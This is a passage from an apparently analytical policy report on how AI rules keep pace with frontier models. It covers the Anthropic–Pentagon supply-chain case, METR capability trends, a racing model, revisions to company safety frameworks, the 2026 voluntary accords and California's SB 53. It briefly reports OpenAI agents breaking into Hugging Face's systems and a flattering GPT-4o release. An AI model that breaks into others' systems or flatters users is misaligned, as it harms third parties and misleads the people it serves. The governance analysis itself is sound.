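Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court distinguished Judge Lin's reasoning rather than rejecting it. Both courts could be right about whether Anthropic counts as a supply chain risk, because they applied different definitions.

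Judge Lin and the appeals court majority reached contradictory conclusions about why the government acted. Judge Lin found that the measures were retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She relied partly on Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" through the press. She also noted that the limits had been in place for two years, during which the department praised Claude, and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The appeals court majority concluded that the designation had nothing to do with Anthropic's advocacy.

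The courts also looked at different kinds of control. In its *Order* (2026) of 8 April, the D.C. Circuit had asked whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivering them. Judge Lin found undisputed evidence that it could not, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left only the department's claim that it couldn't trust the company. The appeals court majority looked instead at what happens before delivery, when Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", in a passage quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

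Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with biological weapons, so this reasoning could apply to many companies besides Anthropic. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The majority might reply that the department must still have reasonable grounds in each case. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, would have required malicious intent under this law too.

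For now, the department can remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Judge Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the wider measures, and other federal agencies may use Anthropic's products. According to news reports in April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was deploying the company's Mythos model. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

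### What rival developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. It has published only parts of the text, which allow the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or department policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a sentence in early March saying that the department would not intentionally use the company's models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The press reported in February that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work.

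OpenAI and Anthropic name similar dangers but treat them differently. Anthropic ruled out lethal autonomous warfare even if the law allowed it, whereas OpenAI's weapons clause bases its limit on law and department policy. OpenAI said its contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so a later change wouldn't loosen the limit. Outsiders can't check how firmly the contract establishes this without seeing the full text.

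OpenAI relies more on technology. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve its own security-cleared staff. Amodei dismissed this "safety layer" as "safety theater" in a memo to employees that later leaked. He was attacking a competitor on the day he lost the government's business, and neither company has published evidence about how well the safeguards work. But if they work as described, OpenAI has more control over its models after delivery than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The department accepted that arrangement, which makes it harder to believe that a supplier's technical control was its main objection to Anthropic.

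### Secret uses and undefined powers

Both contracts leave the public unable to see how the military uses AI. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, an October paper for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases. The Claude dispute shows why. Releasing a model to the public in stages doesn't reveal what an intelligence agency does with a special version of it, and people can't complain about surveillance they don't know is happening.

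Somebody with access to classified work would have to do the checking. An inspector general or a congressional committee could start by reviewing the risk scores that Claude Gov already records, along with a sample of the underlying prompts, without giving Anthropic access to military secrets. The scores would not reveal misuse that looked like ordinary analysis, but neither the company nor the public now has even that much information.

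In October, a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised a different concern, that developers face a growing number of rules and agreements while the government's own powers over them remain vague. Nobody has settled which agency judges whether a company has kept its commitments, or what counts as breaking them. The commentary says the administration had already imposed export controls on one leading developer with little justification. It also cites Michael, now vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, as saying that the government would probably do so again to a company that didn't "cooperate".

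Cato worries that officials could use such powers against a company whose model they consider "too woke", while claiming to act on safety. Even a voluntary agreement means less if a company signs it to avoid an unstated punishment. The commentary also says that a company can't turn to the courts when the government needn't publish its reasons. Anthropic did get two courts to review its treatment, but that supports the underlying point. Judge Lin could test the designation because Congress had defined a supply chain risk and required the department to put its decision in writing and consider milder measures. A judge would have much less to review if an official just declared a model too dangerous to sell.

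Toh's and Cato's concerns are compatible. A law could let independent inspectors see how agencies use AI and require agencies to publish their reasons and hear a developer's reply before acting against it.

### How far a contract can carry a norm

A contract is normally tested when one side accuses the other of breaking it, but Anthropic never accused the department of breaking either ban and probably couldn't have found out if it had. Even asking about military use was risky. An Anthropic executive once questioned a military use of Claude to a contractor. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection, but Michael's memo still listed the question among the reasons for distrust. Steptoe reports that the appeals court also treated Anthropic's complaint about an operation as evidence of risk. Other suppliers could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to ask how the military uses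 their products.

A government can get around a contractual limit even more easily by switching to a competitor. Anthropic could refuse to sell Claude for a use, but it couldn't stop the department from buying a different model the same day. This is the robot makers' dilemma again, and a shared norm would require rival developers to refuse the same uses. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities. This is some sign of support among rivals' staff, but the employees could oppose the government's punishment of Anthropic without agreeing with the company's limits, and they don't decide what their companies sign.

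The dispute did influence the terms that replaced Anthropic's. OpenAI added a sentence on surveillance, which suggests that public attention can lead a company to adopt part of a norm from a competitor's contract, even after the competitor has lost the customer. But as with Anthropic's terms, the company and the government can agree to change that sentence without having to tell anyone else.

A statute would remove the competitive problem, since it would bind the department whichever supplier it chose. Congress could, for instance, require a warrant before agencies use AI to combine purchased data about Americans, or require a human decision before a weapon kills. It could also decide that current law is adequate, which would answer the government's complaint that a private company had taken the decision away from elected officials. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting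 by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Officials would learn more about failures from such reports, but reporting wouldn't settle whether the military may use a working model to watch Americans or to kill without a human decision.

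## Does private development move faster than the rules?

Congress could pass a law defining what the Pentagon may do with AI, but developers would keep releasing models while it debated. How much that delay matters depends partly on how fast the models change and partly on what the law regulates, since some rules become outdated much faster than others.

### How fast the models change

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI models and fits a curve that predicts each model's chance of success from the time the professionals took. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

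METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

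METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists several ways to misread these numbers. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The professionals who set the human times knew no more about each task's background than a new employee would. Models do worse on messier work, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

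Even within software, the horizon averages very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting points and often with weaker data. The rate of growth is therefore a somewhat safer guide for rule-makers than the horizon.

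Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. The top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a gain close to the yearly rate since 2024. Points have no meaning outside the index, so it can show whether progress is speeding up but not how much more a new model can do.

Turnover is also high. According to its log, METR added 14 models to its chart between 6 August 2025 and 8 May 2026, or about one every 20 days. The record for the longest horizon changed hands at least three times in that period. The count of 14 understates the number of releases, because METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate each model and skips some. Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 did not yet have results.

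### How long the EU AI Act took

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious general law on AI so far, and it has been under way for more than five years.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 51 |
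| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 87 |

The last two sets of duties would have begun in August 2026 and August 2027 if the EU had not postponed them.

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by what people would use them for, which works badly for a model with thousands of uses. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models while negotiating the text. The ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), which an OpenAI research tool drafted and the initiative's director edited, credits them with "a degree of real-time adaptation". But the enforcement powers for those models did not take effect until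 almost four years after ChatGPT's release.

METR's trend gives a rough idea of what such a delay costs. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every $d$ months, then a rule that takes $m$ months to write will meet systems that can handle tasks longer by a factor of

$$2^{m/d}$$

A rule that takes 24 months would apply to systems with $2^{24/4} = 64$ times the initial task length if task length doubles every four months, or about 11 times ($2^{24/7}$) if it doubles every seven. Over the 63 months between the Commission's proposal and its enforcement powers, task length would grow by a factor of $2^{63/7} = 512$ even at the slower rate. The 16-month postponement of the duties on hiring and credit adds a factor of 16 at the faster rate and about 5 at the slower one.

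The figures of 11 and 64 differ so much because they assume different doubling times, and nobody knows the doubling time precisely. Being able to do tasks 64 times as long also doesn't make a model 64 times as dangerous, because the danger depends too on who can use it, what tools it has and how well its safeguards work.

Statutes also take longer to make than most other rules. One American judge ruled on invented citations within about seven months of ChatGPT's release, and Anthropic revises its usage policy about once a year. But if the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold even between annual revisions.

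### Rules about conduct and rules about capability

The judge's rule, that lawyers must check every citation they file, doesn't mention any model or ability, so it would apply unchanged to a model that could run a whole lawsuit. The factor of 64 is little help in judging whether this kind of rule about conduct is still adequate. Many of the AI Act's high-risk duties are also about conduct, such as keeping records and having a person oversee the system. Postponing them leaves people unprotected for longer, but the duties may be no more out of date in 2027 than they would have been in 2026.

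Rules about conduct can still become harder to follow as people use AI for more of their work. Suppose a company requires an engineer to read all the code its agents write, and reading code takes a fifth as long as writing it. If the agents produce in a day what would take a person 10 hours to write, one engineer can check it in two hours. If they produce 400 hours' worth a day, checking it takes 80 hours, or ten full-time engineers. The rule is as sensible as before, but the company now has a strong reason to let its engineers skim.

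A rule that depends on a capability threshold can fail much sooner, because a model may reach the threshold before anyone has decided what should happen next. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI planned to halt further development at that level until it had specified good enough safeguards. It had not yet specified them, and said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

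Sixteen months later, OpenAI was still revising the framework when it thought that Astra might have reached the Critical level, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Staff had to decide what the controls should be when they already had the model.

Developers may also be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" for biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

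Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been just as hard to pin down. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company added the threshold in October 2024, split it into two in March 2025 and rewrote it in February, April and July 2026. In July, Anthropic decided that the threshold wouldn't be crossed if AI dramatically sped up research but other things slowed it down enough to keep overall progress steady. The company says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

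A fixed baseline can make a threshold last longer. OpenAI defines its "High" level for biological risk by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so the level doesn't move with the market as DeepSeek's levels do. But testers still have to finish measuring how much a model helps before the next model replaces it.

### Does adoption set the pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that measuring the speed of models is largely beside the point. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they separate four processes:

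- Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation turns those methods into products.
- Adoption is a person's or a firm's decision to use a product.
- Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows, and it may require changes to firms, norms and laws.

METR's time horizons measure progress in AI methods, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect large social effects only as people and organisations adopt AI, which takes decades. Factory owners gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

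Safety concerns slow diffusion further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess within hours by playing against itself. A car company also learns from experience, but it can't let thousands of untested cars crash to learn faster, so developing self-driving cars has taken more than 20 years.

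If they are right, professions and legislatures have much longer to set norms than the doubling times suggest. At first, a new model can only give people the option of using it differently.

US Census Bureau surveys give this view some support. In figures available by August 2026, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, while a time horizon that doubles every four months would grow fourfold over the same period. If adoption kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would take more than four years for half of American firms to use AI, which is enough time to write a decent rule for AI in hiring, even if regulators took as long as the EU does.

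But the survey counts only firms, and people can adopt AI without waiting for an employer. Teenagers took up AI companions before most states had a law about them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how regulators, professional caution and the difficulty of reorganising a workplace slow adoption, but none of these keeps a teenager from using an app on his phone.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples also shows that institutions can adopt a system too soon. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had done well in the company's tests, partly because one of the signs it used was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In real hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals and similar institutions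 are slow to adopt complex models, but these hospitals adopted the tool before anyone discovered the fault.

The argument is weakest for harms that need only one user, or none. A single person might use a model to help make a biological weapon. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't depend on adoption, because the OpenAI model involved was unreleased, according to The Free Press Journal. Before that attack, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". They could reply that a test in which a model can reach the internet is a kind of deployment. But then rules would have to cover internal testing, and the decades they expect diffusion to take would not give regulators more time to write those rules.

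They accept that new dangers need new rules, and they cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices. Regulators responded with new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too quickly. Learning from the crash after it happened was tolerable because prices mostly recovered the same day.

The AI Act's long timetable fits this division better than it might seem to. The duties that take effect last cover uses such as hiring and medical devices, where adoption is gradual, while the rules on general-purpose models apply earlier. But the Commission couldn't enforce those rules until a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and it is unclear how far the Act covers a model that its developer hasn't put on the market.

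### A model of the race

So far the comparison has treated rules as things that stay put while technology moves past them. Competition might also lead companies to weaken rules they have already made. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between $n$ teams to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random from the range 0 to $\mu$.
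2. Each team chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest value of $c - s$ wins, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is its enmity towards its rivals. If $e=1$, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

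The number $\mu$ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When $\mu$ is large, a team gains little by cutting safety. When $\mu=1$, a team gains as much by giving up every precaution as it would by going from the lowest possible skill to the highest.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. The teams are then in identical positions, so they choose the same level of safety and each has a $1/n$ chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning rather than losing is worth $s - s(1-e) = se$ to it. The cut also has a cost, because the team might have won anyway, with probability $1/n$, and its AI is now more likely by $\varepsilon$ to cause a disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

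$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this value is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, $e=1$ and $\mu=1$, it is one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Neither team wants a disaster, and both would be better off if they could agree to be careful.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team leads the second by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can catch up only by cutting its own safety to $s-\Delta$. It would then expect $s-\Delta$ from winning, compared with $s(1-e)$ from letting the leader win. Catching up isn't worthwhile if

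$$s - \Delta \le s(1-e), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader therefore sets its safety at $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead, or at 1 if the lead is large enough. A leader with a narrow lead takes few precautions. If $e=1$ and $\Delta=0.1$, the chance of disaster is 90%.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, $x$. It chooses a safety level of $x/(en-e+1)$, up to a maximum of 1, so the least capable teams take the greatest risks. The table shows the chance of disaster under these formulas when $\mu=1$.

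| Teams | Enmity ($e$) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams and more enmity between them. But if skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking big risks. Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about one another's capabilities. Companies can learn how close their rivals are from public measurements such as METR's, and in this model that knowledge pushes a leader to cut corners.

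That isn't a good reason to stop publishing them, because the teams in the model learn about one another's capabilities but can't make agreements about safety. Real companies that want to agree on precautions need a way to check that the others are taking them, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

The model also leaves out a good deal. It has one race with one prize, nobody can regulate or sue the teams, and precautions never help a team win. AI companies sell one product after another and can lose customers when a product fails. Because the model assumes that precautions slow teams down, it can't be evidence that they do. It does predict that developers will promise less caution when they have close rivals, and people can compare that prediction with what companies do.

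### How companies have changed their own rules

The Decoder mentions reports from spring 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. According to the *Financial Times*, some testers had days where they had once had months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* explains that the company changed its testing methods because it could now develop and release better models more often. It wanted automated tests that could keep up, and occasional deeper studies to check that those tests were sound.

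Faster testing isn't necessarily worse if software can do in an hour what used to take people a week. But automated tests gave good results for the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in April 2025 despite some testers' doubts. In October 2024, Anthropic had extended the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval made staff focus on frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones.

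OpenAI's framework also includes a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, though the full text is narrower than the line that critics quoted. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, and it must then meet three conditions:

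- Lowering its safeguards doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that its safeguards achieve less once an equally dangerous model is available without them. Suppose OpenAI's model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's refuses only half. Most people with bad intentions will use the rival's, so relaxing OpenAI's filters might add little to the total risk.

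As with DeepSeek's levels, one careless release could then loosen the conditions for other companies. The third condition sets a limit, and read literally, it would require OpenAI to tighten its safeguards again if its rival did. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, including the one about overall risk, which is the hardest to measure.

Anthropic made the more prominent change on 24 February 2026, when it removed a pledge to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. The pledge, quoted by PC Gamer, dated from the company's original *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023. Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

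Anthropic's fuller explanation is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. In 2023 Anthropic had hoped that governments would act once models reached worrying capabilities, but it found that they had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. It also concluded that some of the safeguards it expected to need might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND that calls the strictest level of protection against model theft "currently not possible".

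In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the pledge was always conditional. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second went further and let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Both exceptions were in footnotes, and Anthropic didn't correct the many people who thought the pledge was firm.

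Williams and Freund also argue that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force the company to pause. They first reacted badly to the new version but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still think that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some of them have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

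Anthropic kept its protections, including the filters that block help with biological weapons. It replaced the pledge with published safety goals, which it describes as non-binding, and with regular reports on the overall risk from its models. It also moved a tougher security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing its models, from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the industry.

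Anthropic still promises, in two cases, to hold back a model that could do most of the work of a large research team. The first is if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then wait until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. The second is if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched.

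The first promise closely resembles the leader's choice in the racing model, since Anthropic would be most cautious when its rivals are far behind. The second goes beyond the model because Anthropic offers to match other companies' caution, which might let competitors escape the race. Both depend on Anthropic knowing what its rivals have built and how they protect it, and it admits that in many cases it won't have enough information.

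Anthropic gives competition as a reason for changing its own rule, which is fairly good evidence that competition can weaken a rule. It isn't evidence that a careless rival had already overtaken a careful company. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it changed the rule because of what it expected others to do. Teams in the racing model also cut their safety in response to what they expect from their rivals.

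Competition has also spread some rules. Anthropic wanted its policy to start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example. California, New York and the EU then began to require such frameworks by law. Companies may find it easier to copy one another's documents and filters than a promise to stop, since stopping puts a company at a far greater disadvantage if nobody else does it.

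Even that cost is uncertain. On 30 November 2026, nine months after it withdrew the pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delays as costly. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news.

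## Which laws and agreements can be revised fast enough?

Anthropic could withdraw its pledge to pause training because it wrote the pledge itself. A self-written rule is easy to update as models change, but other people can't rely on it. In the autumn of 2026, governments and developers looked for rules that would be harder to abandon but still quick to write. These rules differ in how long they take to write, how people can revise them, who checks compliance and what happens after a breach.

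### Three agreements in ten weeks

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
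2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Each layer checks the earlier ones, much as in a bank's risk controls. But the reports go only to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to show them to a regulator or the public. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports a statement that it might eventually be sensible to turn the steps into binding law.

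The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, 65 days after it was signed. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies then agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls these deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord itself "nonbinding".

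AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, argues that every signatory already had all four layers and that the accord falls short of what the companies had publicly demanded that month. It also suggests that the signatories were writing a future law to suit themselves, since smaller developers would have to build from nothing what the signatories already had. That motive is hard to test. The claim that nothing needed to change is hard to reconcile with the December deadlines, because a company that already had a suitable auditor wouldn't need until the end of the year to hire one.

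The Paris call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists as signatories six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four civil-society groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Canadian news site BetaKit reports that the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. The British and Japanese prime ministers took part in the meeting, but their countries aren't among the six.

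According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), evaluations under the Paris call should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The directory could matter more than the promises because, on Bicchieri's account, people follow a norm partly because they see others following it, and a developer could look up whether its rivals had let anyone test their models. But the French presidency did not give a timetable or specify any sanctions.

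The Dumfries House Principles were launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. King Charles had brought AI executives together in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then ran confidential talks that produced the ten principles. Their aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", according to the launch text in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). It is unclear whether the companies signed them. LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes the companies as signatories, while Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that they helped draft the principles but none formally signed.

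One principle is that a human must actually make, not just approve, any decision to kill, convict, or deny someone care or liberty. Anthropic had lost the Pentagon's business over a similar limit on weapons, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have now supported the general idea too, but none of them has to put it in a contract. Another principle leaves red lines on bioweapons and self-replicating AI to an international agreement. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that Britain wants the G20 countries to ratify a global agreement on AI in November 2027.

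Only two of the large developers took part in all three agreements.

| Company | Joint Commitment | Paris call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Took part |
| Google, Nvidia | Signed | Did not sign | Took part |
| Microsoft | Did not sign | Signed | Took part |
| Amazon | Did not sign | Did not sign | Took part |
| Meta, xAI | Signed | Did not sign | Not named |
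| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | Not named |

### What became of the promises of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on what models can do. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric. OpenAI did best with 83%, and the average was only a little over half. For the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores were based only on what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may protect its weights well, but nobody outside could tell whether it had kept its promise.

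Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how a company can stretch a commitment without openly breaking it. Google let the public use the model in March 2025 but did not publish any safety documentation for it until about three weeks later. Google said the early version was experimental. The 2023 commitment covered "significant" public releases, and Google could decide whether this was one.

These results suggest that companies will probably carry out the visible parts of the Joint Commitment, such as naming an auditor, but that outsiders will learn little about the rest unless the companies publish the audits.

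### Can a regulator enforce a promise?

A voluntary commitment may have legal force. Londono (2026) argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can punish companies that break their public promises. The FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices, and a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC can apply this test without a new AI law.

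The agency has used this power against technology companies. Zoom had told users that its video calls were end-to-end encrypted, but the company held keys that could unlock them. In a 2020 settlement with the FTC, Zoom agreed to run a security programme and submit to outside assessments, but it paid no fine.

Zoom made a factual claim, whereas the Joint Commitment mostly concerns what companies "should" do. A company that "will aim to" hold a meeting hasn't deceived anyone if the meeting never happens. The FTC would have a much better case against a company that falsely announced in January that an independent auditor had approved its controls. Consumer law also fits some victims poorly, such as Hugging Face, which hadn't relied on any promise from OpenAI before OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

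The politics are uncertain too. The FTC is already investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies contain their agents and disclose incidents. But AI Central reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has described the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would catch bad actors.

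Another drawback is that a company can avoid this kind of liability by promising less. A statute can prevent this by requiring the company to make a promise.

### How California's SB 53 works

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, does this. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required yearly outside audits. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

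The law applies to developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. It puts the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must do the following:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and explain any important change within 30 days
- publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months
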